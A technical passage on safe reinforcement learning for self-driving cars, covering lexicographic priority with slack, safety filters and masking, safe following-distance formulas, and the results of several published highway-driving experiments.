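*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that keep the objectives separate. One version estimates one action value for safety and another for speed. In each state, it keeps every action whose safety value is within a small tolerance τ (the slack) of the highest, then chooses the one with the highest speed value. In the example below, the numbers are invented and the safety value is minus the expected number of crashes.

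| Action | Safety value | Speed value |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | −0.0300 | 24 |
| Change left | −0.0108 | 23 |
| Keep | −0.0105 | 22 |
| Change right | −0.0140 | 21 |
| Slower | −0.0100 | 18 |

Without slack, the car slows down, but a slack of 0.001 also allows it to change lanes to the left or keep the same speed, and it changes lanes. When the algorithm updates the speed values, it assumes that later actions will also come from the allowed set. Otherwise the car might choose a lane to prepare for a fast manoeuvre that it later has to rule out as unsafe.

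The slack is necessary because the values are estimates. Without it, a difference of 0.0001 due to noise would decide the action, and speed would hardly ever matter. Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a lexicographically optimal policy if the states and actions are finite, the car keeps trying every action in every state, and τ is smaller than the smallest difference between any two action values. The last condition presumably applies only to actions with different values, because otherwise it would rule out ties, and without ties the second objective would never matter. The designer usually can't know the smallest difference in advance.

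They also give a guarantee for any slack. In the long run, the expected return on safety falls short of the best possible by at most

τ/(1 − γ)

because the car can give up τ at every step, and the discounted sum of these losses is τ + γτ + γ²τ + …. With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.001 per decision can add up to 0.1, or ten extra crashes per hundred drives before allowing for discounting. To limit the total to one in a million, τ would have to be one in a hundred million. A network that has seen few crashes can't estimate risk nearly that precisely.

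A second version of the method uses policy gradients. It improves safety first and speed more slowly, using Lagrange multipliers to keep safety close to the level already reached. This resembles training with a budget, except that the algorithm finds the limit itself. Skalse and colleagues consider this useful when the designer wants the safest possible policy but doesn't know how safe that is. Even if no policy can meet a budget of zero crashes, a lexicographic order still ranks policies with the fewest crashes highest. But the algorithm may settle on a policy that is safer than similar ones without being the safest possible, and it doesn't prevent crashes during training.

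### Tests on three tasks

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three methods that use constraints, running each algorithm ten times on each task. The driving task used highway-env's intersection with dense traffic, where the car earned 10 points for reaching its destination and incurred a cost of 1 for each collision. All the algorithms, with or without strict priority, had about the same collision cost as a car that acted at random, but they learned to earn more reward than it did. Of the methods that handled cost separately, the most successful were a lexicographic policy-gradient method and the multiplier method RCPO.

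Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because an algorithm that can't improve on its first objective still improves on its second. In a car, this is dangerous. If the algorithm can't tell which actions are safer, they all pass the safety comparison and it chooses by reward alone. The car gets better at reaching its destination but still collides as often as a car that acts at random, because putting safety strictly first gives no protection when the car hasn't learned what is dangerous.

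In another task, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid with unsafe squares, and each step had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. The value-based lexicographic method was the safest but earned no reward. The lexicographic policy-gradient methods were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward. In the third task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the value-based method did best, with high safety and about as much reward as methods that ignored safety. The results therefore depend heavily on the algorithm and the task, and none of the three tests shows that strict priority makes a car safer in traffic.

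### The car that never sets off

An agent that is safe and earns nothing may have learned badly, but for a car this can be what strict priority requires. Suppose a car has no risk of crashing if it stays at home, a risk of one crash per million trips if it drives at 20 m/s, and three times that risk at 30 m/s. A car that puts safety strictly first stays at home however important the trip is, and would do so even if the risk of driving fell to one crash per billion trips.

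The designer could remove this option, reasoning that the passenger decides whether to travel. The car then drives at 20 m/s even if the road is empty and the passenger urgently needs a hospital. If 15 m/s is slightly safer, it drives at 15 m/s. Speed affects the choice only when two options are exactly equally safe, which almost never happens in real traffic.

If the designer allows some slack, the car drives. It chooses 20 m/s with a slack of one or two crashes per million trips, and 30 m/s with a slack of three. But because staying at home has no risk, the slack is the same as a crash budget. Raising it from two crashes per million trips to three increases the car's speed by 10 m/s, so the designer is again deciding how much danger to accept for more speed.

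Slack and a budget differ when the car can't stay at home. Slack is measured from the safest available option, so it can always be met, while a budget may be impossible to meet in dangerous traffic. With slack, though, removing an option the car wouldn't have chosen can, strangely, raise its crash risk. With a slack of two crashes per million trips, the car drives at 20 m/s if it can also stay at home. If it can't, the safest option already has a risk of one per million, so the limit rises to three and the car drives at 30 m/s, which triples its crash risk.

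Comparing the options in pairs doesn't help, because the resulting preferences violate transitivity. With the same slack, driving at 20 m/s beats staying at home, because the difference in risk is within the slack and the car makes progress. For the same reason, 30 m/s beats 20 m/s. But staying at home beats 30 m/s, because their risks differ by three, which is more than the slack allows. Strict priority gives up only continuity, but a designer who tries to make it practical can easily lose another axiom as well.

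### Whether one reward is enough

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, argued that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could explain intelligence and all its abilities. An agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles, for example, might have to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this claim about how intelligence arises from Sutton's older hypothesis about what goals are. Silver and colleagues also held that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of several objectives.

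Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022). They treat an agent that does whatever it takes to collect pebbles as a warning, because its reward takes no account of the people in its way. They argue that designers should give an agent its objectives separately, because a weighted sum can miss good compromises whatever the weights, and an agent trained on one fixed sum has to be retrained when people's priorities change. The retraining objection is weaker, since Gigaflow can follow new weights without further training.

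Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a single reward can rank policies by a weighted sum of objectives but can't reproduce any other ranking. Both sides can accept this and still disagree about whether people have good reason to want a ranking that isn't a weighted sum. For safety, the answer depends on whether continuity is a reasonable demand.

One argument for continuity is that people accept small risks for small benefits all the time, and few regard this as a mistake. Someone who drives across town for a better dinner slightly raises the chance of killing a pedestrian. Countries set speed limits far above the speed that would minimise deaths. A person who followed Safety First would give up every pleasure that involved the slightest extra danger. A government that refuses to put a price on preventing a death still makes the trade-off. If it spends ten times as much to prevent a death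 on the railway as on the road, it has in effect set two prices, and it could save more lives with the same money by moving some of it to the roads.

The case against continuity starts from harms that no number of small benefits seems to justify. If each second saved has a fixed value and a death has a finite penalty, then running over one pedestrian is worthwhile if it saves enough passengers a few seconds each. Many people reject this even when the total time saved is huge, because each passenger would lose only a few seconds by waiting, while the pedestrian would die. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a lexicographic order suits only objectives that can't be traded off against each other, and that such cases may be less common in practice. One application they suggest is keeping an AI system confined to a test environment.

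The pedestrian example is a strong objection to weighing every harm against benefits, but it doesn't justify Safety First. Someone can believe that a car must never deliberately hit a person to save time and still accept the tiny risk of an ordinary drive. Safety First rules out the ordinary drive too, because any chance of a crash outweighs every benefit. A rule against particular actions, such as accelerating towards someone in the road, fits this belief better because it forbids running people over to save time but permits ordinary driving.

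## Checking actions outside the learned objective

In reinforcement learning, a safety filter, also called a shield or safety layer, usually enforces rules against particular actions. It tests each action before the car carries it out and blocks or changes any that break a rule. The policy can then learn from a reward for speed, comfort or progress, while safety depends on the rules rather than on the size of a penalty.

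### Learned desires and a fixed planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed such a design in 2016. They split the driving policy into a neural network, which observes the traffic and outputs "desires", and a planner, which turns them into a path and involves no learning.

The desires consist of a target speed, a position across the road, and a label for every other vehicle: give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep clear of it. The planner describes a path by ten points, a tenth of a second apart, and gives each path a penalty. The penalty is higher if the path's speed or position differs from the desired one. If the label is "give way", the penalty is also higher unless the car reaches the point where the two paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle. The planner then picks the path with the lowest penalty that satisfies the hard constraints. For example, the path may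 not leave the road or come close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time.

If the network outputs the goal of pulling out in front of a lorry that isn't slowing down, the planner still has to choose a path that keeps clear of the lorry. The reward therefore doesn't need the very large collision penalty that makes returns so noisy.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the design on a double merge, where vehicles join a road from both sides and some have to cross to the other side. They used proprietary software, call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, and give no crash rates. The constraints rely on predictions of what other drivers will do. Each path also covers only one second, but a car that travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs five seconds to stop. A path can therefore be clear for its whole length and still end too close to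 the vehicle in front, so a rule for highways has to cover a longer time.

### The safe following distance

Like the RSS formula in Abouelazm and colleagues' risk term, a simple rule for the safe distance subtracts the stopping distance of the vehicle in front from that of the car behind. It assumes that the car behind keeps its speed v for a reaction time ρ and then brakes at a rate b, while the vehicle in front, with speed v_front, brakes at a rate b_front from the start. The gap must then be at least

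d = v·ρ + v²/(2b) − v_front²/(2·b_front)

A car is travelling at 30 m/s behind a vehicle travelling at 25 m/s. If the car takes one second to react and both brake at 6 m/s², the safe distance is 30 + 75 − 52.1 = 52.9 metres.

The simple formula can fail when the vehicle in front brakes more weakly than the car behind. A heavy lorry that brakes at only 3 m/s² needs 104 metres to stop, and the formula gives a safe distance of less than a metre. But at that distance the car would hit the lorry while both were still moving. The car gains 6.5 metres on the lorry during the reaction time and another 10.7 metres before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of at least 17.2 metres. Yan and colleagues include a separate formula for this case, but print the second distance with a minus sign. This must be a mistake, since the car needs more room if it closes in further.

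### One decision with a filter

Suppose the car makes one decision a second, so that the decision interval can serve as the reaction time. It travels at 30 m/s, 54 metres behind a vehicle doing 25 m/s. The actions "faster" and "slower" raise and lower its speed by 2 m/s over the next second.

First, the policy proposes an action, in this case "faster". The filter then assumes that the vehicle in front brakes fully from now on, while the car carries out the proposed action for one second and then brakes fully too. This gives the gap that each action requires:

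| Action | Speed after one second | Gap required |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 32 m/s | 64.3 m |
| Keep | 30 m/s | 52.9 m |
| Slower | 28 m/s | 42.3 m |

With a gap of 54 metres, "keep" and "slower" pass the test and "faster" fails. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three ways to deal with an unsafe action:

- Masking removes it before the policy chooses. The car takes the best of the remaining actions, which might be "keep".
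- Replacement lets the policy choose and then substitutes a safe action, either at random or from a fixed emergency controller. The car might slow down.
- Projection substitutes the closest safe action. This works best when actions are continuous quantities. If the policy asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s², the filter reduces it to about 0.2 m/s².

Finally, the car carries out the permitted action, and the learning algorithm receives a record of what happened.

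A filter can guarantee safety only if every action it approves leaves at least one safe action for the next step, whatever happens in between. If the car starts in a safe state, it then always has a safe action. That action may have to be an emergency one from outside the policy's usual choices. For example, if another driver cuts in and reduces the gap to 40 metres, all three actions in the table fail, but immediate full braking needs only 22.9 metres.

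The filter may reject harmless actions, but it must never approve a dangerous one. Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms. All the methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average. Neither task involves traffic, so the ranking may not hold for cars.

### What the agent records

When the filter turns "faster" into "slower", the designer has to decide which of the two actions goes into the agent's record.

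If the agent records "faster", it learns that this action leads to a gentle slowdown and no crash. The filter is then part of the environment the agent learns from. PPO and similar algorithms need this record because their updates depend on how likely the policy was to choose the recorded action. But the agent never learns that accelerating towards a lorry is dangerous, because during training it never was. It may propose "faster" at every step and leave all the braking to the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent can come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. A car trained this way could drive into the vehicle ahead once the filter is removed.

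If the agent records "slower", it learns the true effect of slowing down. DQN can use this record because it can learn from actions that its own policy didn't choose. But the agent still has no experience of "faster" in this situation. The network estimates the value of "faster" from situations where the filter allowed it and it usually led to a good reward, so the agent may keep proposing it.

The 2019 study *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* stored two records for each rejected action, one pairing the executed action with its real outcome and the other pairing the rejected action with the reward for a collision. The agent could then learn to avoid dangerous actions without crashing. Krasowski and colleagues similarly found that deducting a penalty whenever the filter intervened improved training on their two tasks. Such a penalty puts a safety term back into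 the reward, but the filter still prevents the crash if the penalty is too small. A more serious drawback is that every false alarm teaches the agent to avoid a harmless action.

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a policy trained without a filter may come to rely on unsafe actions. If a filter added after training blocks those actions, the policy may perform poorly or fail because it hasn't learned a safe alternative. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore pairs each robot's policy with the same filter in training and in use, so that the policy can learn to avoid unnecessary interventions.

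### Early highway experiments

The filter in the 2019 study required the gap to be more than 15 metres after three more seconds of closing at the current rate, so a car closing in at 5 m/s needed a gap of more than 30 metres. If the gap was too small, the filter held the speed or braked, depending on the time to collision. It also stopped the car from leaving the road and aborted lane changes that had become unsafe. The car drove on a three-lane loop with up to 30 other vehicles. The agent, which always ended in a collision without the filter, learned to drive well with it in about 2,000 episodes.

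This rule is far more lenient than a worst-case rule. In the study, the hardest braking was 4 m/s² and the car made one decision a second. Under those conditions, a worst-case rule would require a car at 30 m/s to stay 64 metres behind one at 25 m/s, more than twice the distance the filter required. The filter evidently worked because the simulated drivers seldom braked that hard for long.

The trained agent still needed its filter. In a further test over 30,000 episodes, the agent kept learning from rejected actions, and the number of interventions fell but never reached zero. The paper suggests this was because the network's estimates were imperfect and the safety rules were too rigid.

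*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows why it matters whether the mask applies during learning or only when the agent acts. Its example can be recast as a choice of lane. The left lane leads to a manoeuvre worth 3 points, but the mask forbids it, and the only permitted alternative there is worth 1. The right lane is worth 2. An agent that learned without the mask values the left lane at 3, so it moves left and gets 1 point instead of 2.

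Constrained Q-learning applies the mask while the agent learns:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum covers only the actions a′ that the filter allows in the next state. The left lane then has a value of 1, ignoring discounting, and the agent chooses the right lane. Kalweit and colleagues also compared their method with Q-learning that used an infinite penalty for unsafe states. Their method needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy when there was one tempting but unsafe path, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten. The penalised agent had to learn that each path was dangerous, while the mask excluded all of them from the start.

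The method can also limit the agent's behavior over several steps, for example to fewer than two lane changes in ten seconds. The agent has to learn to predict whether it will meet such a limit, so it isn't guaranteed to meet it. Kalweit and colleagues tested the method on lane changes in the SUMO simulator, with constraints for safety, comfort and keeping right. They report that it outperformed reward shaping, masking applied only after training, and a Lagrangian method. They also trained an agent on 147 hours of recorded traffic from German highways.

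### A language model with a safety planner

*LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also separates a learned decision from a fixed planner, and tests this design in highway-env. A small language model reads a description of the traffic and chooses whether to move left, move right or stay in lane. A planner then calculates acceleration and steering for the next two seconds.

The planner uses a control barrier function, which measures how far the car is from breaking a safety rule. For the vehicle ahead, it is

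h = gap − α·v − r

where α and r are constants set by the designer. The car is safe as long as h isn't negative. The planner requires h to keep at least a fifth of its value from one step to the next, and each step lasts 0.2 seconds. A margin of 10 metres can therefore shrink to 2 metres in one step and to 0.4 in the next, but it can't become negative.

Sometimes no combination of braking and steering satisfies every constraint, for instance after another driver cuts in. The planner can then break a constraint by an amount called the slack, which it penalizes when choosing a path. The slack ensures that the planner always finds a path, but it weakens the "safety guarantees" in the paper's title, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh this penalty and lead the planner to choose an unsafe path. The reward still deducts points for collisions and for short times to collision.

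Shu and colleagues tested each driver on 100 one-minute drives at three traffic densities. A drive succeeded if it ended without a collision or a planning failure.

| Driver | Success, light traffic | Medium | Dense | Mean speed, light | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 67% | 24% | 7% | 22.2 m/s | 19.5 m/s |
| PPO | 60% | 12% | 5% | 21.6 m/s | 19.1 m/s |
| PPO with an attention network | 94% | 22% | 2% | 20.0 m/s | 9.1 m/s |
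| SO-DM (decision system with a safety planner) | 32% | 3% | 0% | 24.2 m/s | 24.2 m/s |
| DRB-FSM (rules with a safety planner) | 29% | 10% | 2% | 24.1 m/s | 24.3 m/s |
| LA-RL | 100% | 98% | 84% | 22.4 m/s | 17.8 m/s |

LA-RL was by far the most reliable method, and in light traffic it was also slightly faster than DQN. Speeds in dense traffic are hard to compare because most of the other methods failed early. Shu and colleagues attribute the poor results of SO-DM and DRB-FSM mainly to their planners' lack of slack, since the planners often braked too late or found no permitted path. A strict constraint can therefore be less safe in practice than one with slack. LA-RL still failed about once every 6 kilometres in dense traffic, based on its average distance per drive.

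In a separate comparison on more crowded roads, Shu and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Four lanes | Five lanes | Five lanes, denser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 97.5%, 20.6 m/s | 92.5%, 20.6 m/s | 80%, 20.6 m/s |
| Lower cost for slack | 90%, 21.7 m/s | 87.5%, 21.4 m/s | 77.5%, 21.2 m/s |
| highway-env's own reward | 92.5%, 20.2 m/s | 85%, 20.7 m/s | 80%, 20.1 m/s |

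When the penalty on slack was lower, the car drove faster and failed more often in all three settings. The success rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only 40 drives per setting, so each difference between the first two rows amounts to one to three drives. Still, the direction is expected, since a lower penalty discourages breaking a safety constraint to gain speed less strongly.

The last row shows how much a planner can compensate for a lenient reward. LA-RL uses a discount factor of 0.8, at which highway-env's default reward tolerates very frequent crashes. The system still completed 80% to 92.5% of its 30-second drives with this reward. The agent chose only the lane and the planner set the speed, so the agent had less opportunity to exploit the reward. Shu and colleagues didn't test LA-RL without the planner, so it's unclear how much the planner and the language model each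 contributed.

### A reward machine and eleven networks

Yan and colleagues used the safe distance in both the reward and the filter. The reward comes from a reward machine, a small set of states with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. The machine can track a task's stages. For example, it could reward a car for taking an exit only if the car had first moved into the correct lane.

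Yan and colleagues' machine has four states: keeping the lane with a safe gap, keeping the lane with an unsafe gap, changing lanes with safe gaps, and changing lanes with an unsafe gap. The reward is the car's speed divided by the desired speed in the two safe states, and zero in the two unsafe states. The state depends only on the current situation, so this machine amounts to a table with four rows.

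The filter works with eleven DQNs. One can choose among four actions: faster, keep, slower and change lane. If it chooses an action that fails the safety test, one of four networks that lack that action takes over. If that network's choice fails too, one of six networks chooses between the two remaining actions. Each network learns from the steps it controls, and therefore from actions the car carried out.

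Yan and colleagues tested the system in CARLA against several other driving systems. One used an adjustable Lagrange multiplier, and another handed control to a rule-based driver in dangerous situations. A third used a single DQN and took the highest-valued action that passed the safety test. In the harder versions of each task, vehicles in the next lane sometimes forced their way in front of the car. The table gives the share of drives without a collision.

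| Task | DQN | Lagrangian DQN | Rule-based takeover | DQN with filter | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 96.9% | 89.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 48.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 97.8% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 5.0% | 37.9% | 78.1% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 62.0% | 48.7% | 85.3% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
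| Exiting, forced lane changes | 27.5% | 64.2% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 92.7% |

In ordinary traffic, the single DQN with a filter was practically as safe as the full system. During training, both avoided almost all collisions, whereas the plain DQN crashed in nearly every episode. A safety budget does not provide this protection during training.

The full system completed the task more often, taking its exit in 80.2% of drives, compared with 42.3% for the single DQN with a filter. Forced lane changes also widened the gap in safety. On a three-lane road, the full system averaged 7.34 m/s without a collision, but with forced lane changes it slowed to 6.69 m/s and crashed in 13.4% of drives. The paper's conclusion that the system stays collision-free in training and in use therefore applies only to ordinary traffic.

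Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the system in the two-lane task with forced lane changes:

| Version | Drives without a collision | Training episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.9% | 100% |
| Without the reward machine | 87.1% | 98.3% |
| Without the expert networks | 38.8% | 74.3% |
| Without the mapping rules | 37.7% | 0% |

The mapping rules adapt the safety test to more complex traffic, for example by counting a vehicle that straddles two lanes as being in both. Adding them to the single DQN with a filter raised its crash-free rate in this task from 38.0% to 87.5%, so most of the improvement came from a better description of the traffic. Removing the expert networks probably did so much damage because the safety test chooses between them. The reward machine had a smaller effect on safety.

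### When the guarantee fails

A filter's guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything relevant to safety, including all the uncertainty about how the vehicle and its surroundings will behave. The safe distance, for example, depends heavily on these assumptions. The car again travels at 30 m/s and the vehicle in front at 25 m/s.

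| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Reaction time 1 s, both brake at 6 m/s² | 52.9 m |
| Reaction time 0.125 s | 26.7 m |
| Vehicle in front brakes at 8 m/s² | 65.9 m |
| Wet road, both brake at 3 m/s² | 75.8 m |
| Vehicle in front stops instantly | 105 m |

Yan and colleagues set the reaction time to 0.125 seconds, the length of one simulation step. That may suit a computer in a simulator, but a real car needs time to process its sensor data and apply the brakes. They also limit the car to 10 m/s, about a third of normal highway speed.

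The simulated car gets the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles from the simulator, and its only sensor detects collisions. On a real road, it would have to measure those positions and speeds, and small errors would matter. If it measured the speed of the vehicle ahead as 26 m/s instead of 25, the calculated distance would be 4.3 metres too short.

No following distance protects a car from every driver who swerves into it. Designers therefore often settle for what Krasowski and colleagues call legal safety, which doesn't count unavoidable collisions caused by others as the car's failures. This guarantee may establish who is to blame for a crash, but passengers can't use it to judge how likely they are to crash.

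The filter may also have no safe action left to allow. When a car has too little room in front, behind and in the next lane, Yan and colleagues' safety table allows it only to keep its speed. The table lists this action as safe, although the gap in front is already too small and may be shrinking.

### The price of a strict filter

A stricter filter leaves the car with fewer options. Suppose a car needs to merge between two vehicles, all travelling at 30 m/s. With a reaction time of one second and equal braking, it needs a gap of 65 metres: 30 in front, 30 behind and 5 for itself. If other drivers keep a two-second distance, the gaps are 60 metres long and the car cannot merge unless someone makes room. With the RSS values in Abouelazm and colleagues' reward, the merge would require a gap of 163 metres.

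The designer therefore still has to trade safety against performance when choosing the filter's parameters. If the designer assumes that vehicles in front never brake harder than 6 m/s², a collision could happen whenever one does. Assuming that they might stop instantly avoids this risk but doubles the following distance. In LA-RL, the penalty on slack sets the trade-off more directly, as a weight on safety inside the planner.

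A filter is still easier to judge than a combined reward. Engineers can measure reaction times and braking rates on a test track, and they can check the rule without knowing what the network has learned. Unlike a break-even crash rate, the safe distance doesn't depend on the discount factor or the length of an episode.

### Reducing the cost

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses the common objection that blocked actions interfere with learning and make the final policy worse. It proves that if every action passes through a safety filter during training, the agent can treat the road and filter together as an ordinary environment. In the long run, it performs as well as an agent trained with the safety constraints in mind. An overcautious filter still reduces performance, because no policy can recover the speed lost when the filter blocks safe actions.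 The proof also doesn't establish how long the agent must train to reach this long-run performance.

Walter and colleagues found results consistent with this on three control tasks, where agents trained with a safeguard performed at least as well as agents trained without one. The tests ran in simulators whose equations the learning algorithm could use directly, and they didn't include traffic.

When a machine is too complex for a simple safety formula, the filter can be learned. *FAITH* (2026) trains one network to perform the task and others to assess safety and correct actions. The task reward contains no safety term, so the task network avoids gradient conflict. But the safety networks are trained on stored experience, including unsafe moments, and can be wrong about situations that rarely appear in it.

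Filters can also adapt to uncertainty instead of always assuming the worst case. Krasowski and colleagues describe methods that start from a small set of states known to be safe and extend it as the agent gains experience. Other methods estimate the probability that an action is safe. These methods are useful when the errors in a model or sensor have no known limit, but they sometimes miss an unsafe action.

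For example, a filter could subtract a margin from the measured speed of the vehicle ahead and adjust the margin to the visibility. Suppose the measurement has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s in clear weather and 1 m/s in fog, and the margin is two standard deviations. With the other values as before, the car stays 54.6 metres behind the vehicle ahead in clear weather and 60.9 metres behind it in fog. A filter that always used the fog margin would keep the car over 6 metres farther back than necessary in clear weather.

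The designer still has to choose the margin. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the true speed is below the assumed speed in 2.3% of measurements with a margin of two standard deviations, and in 0.13% with a margin of three. In fog, the larger margin adds 3.8 metres to the following distance.
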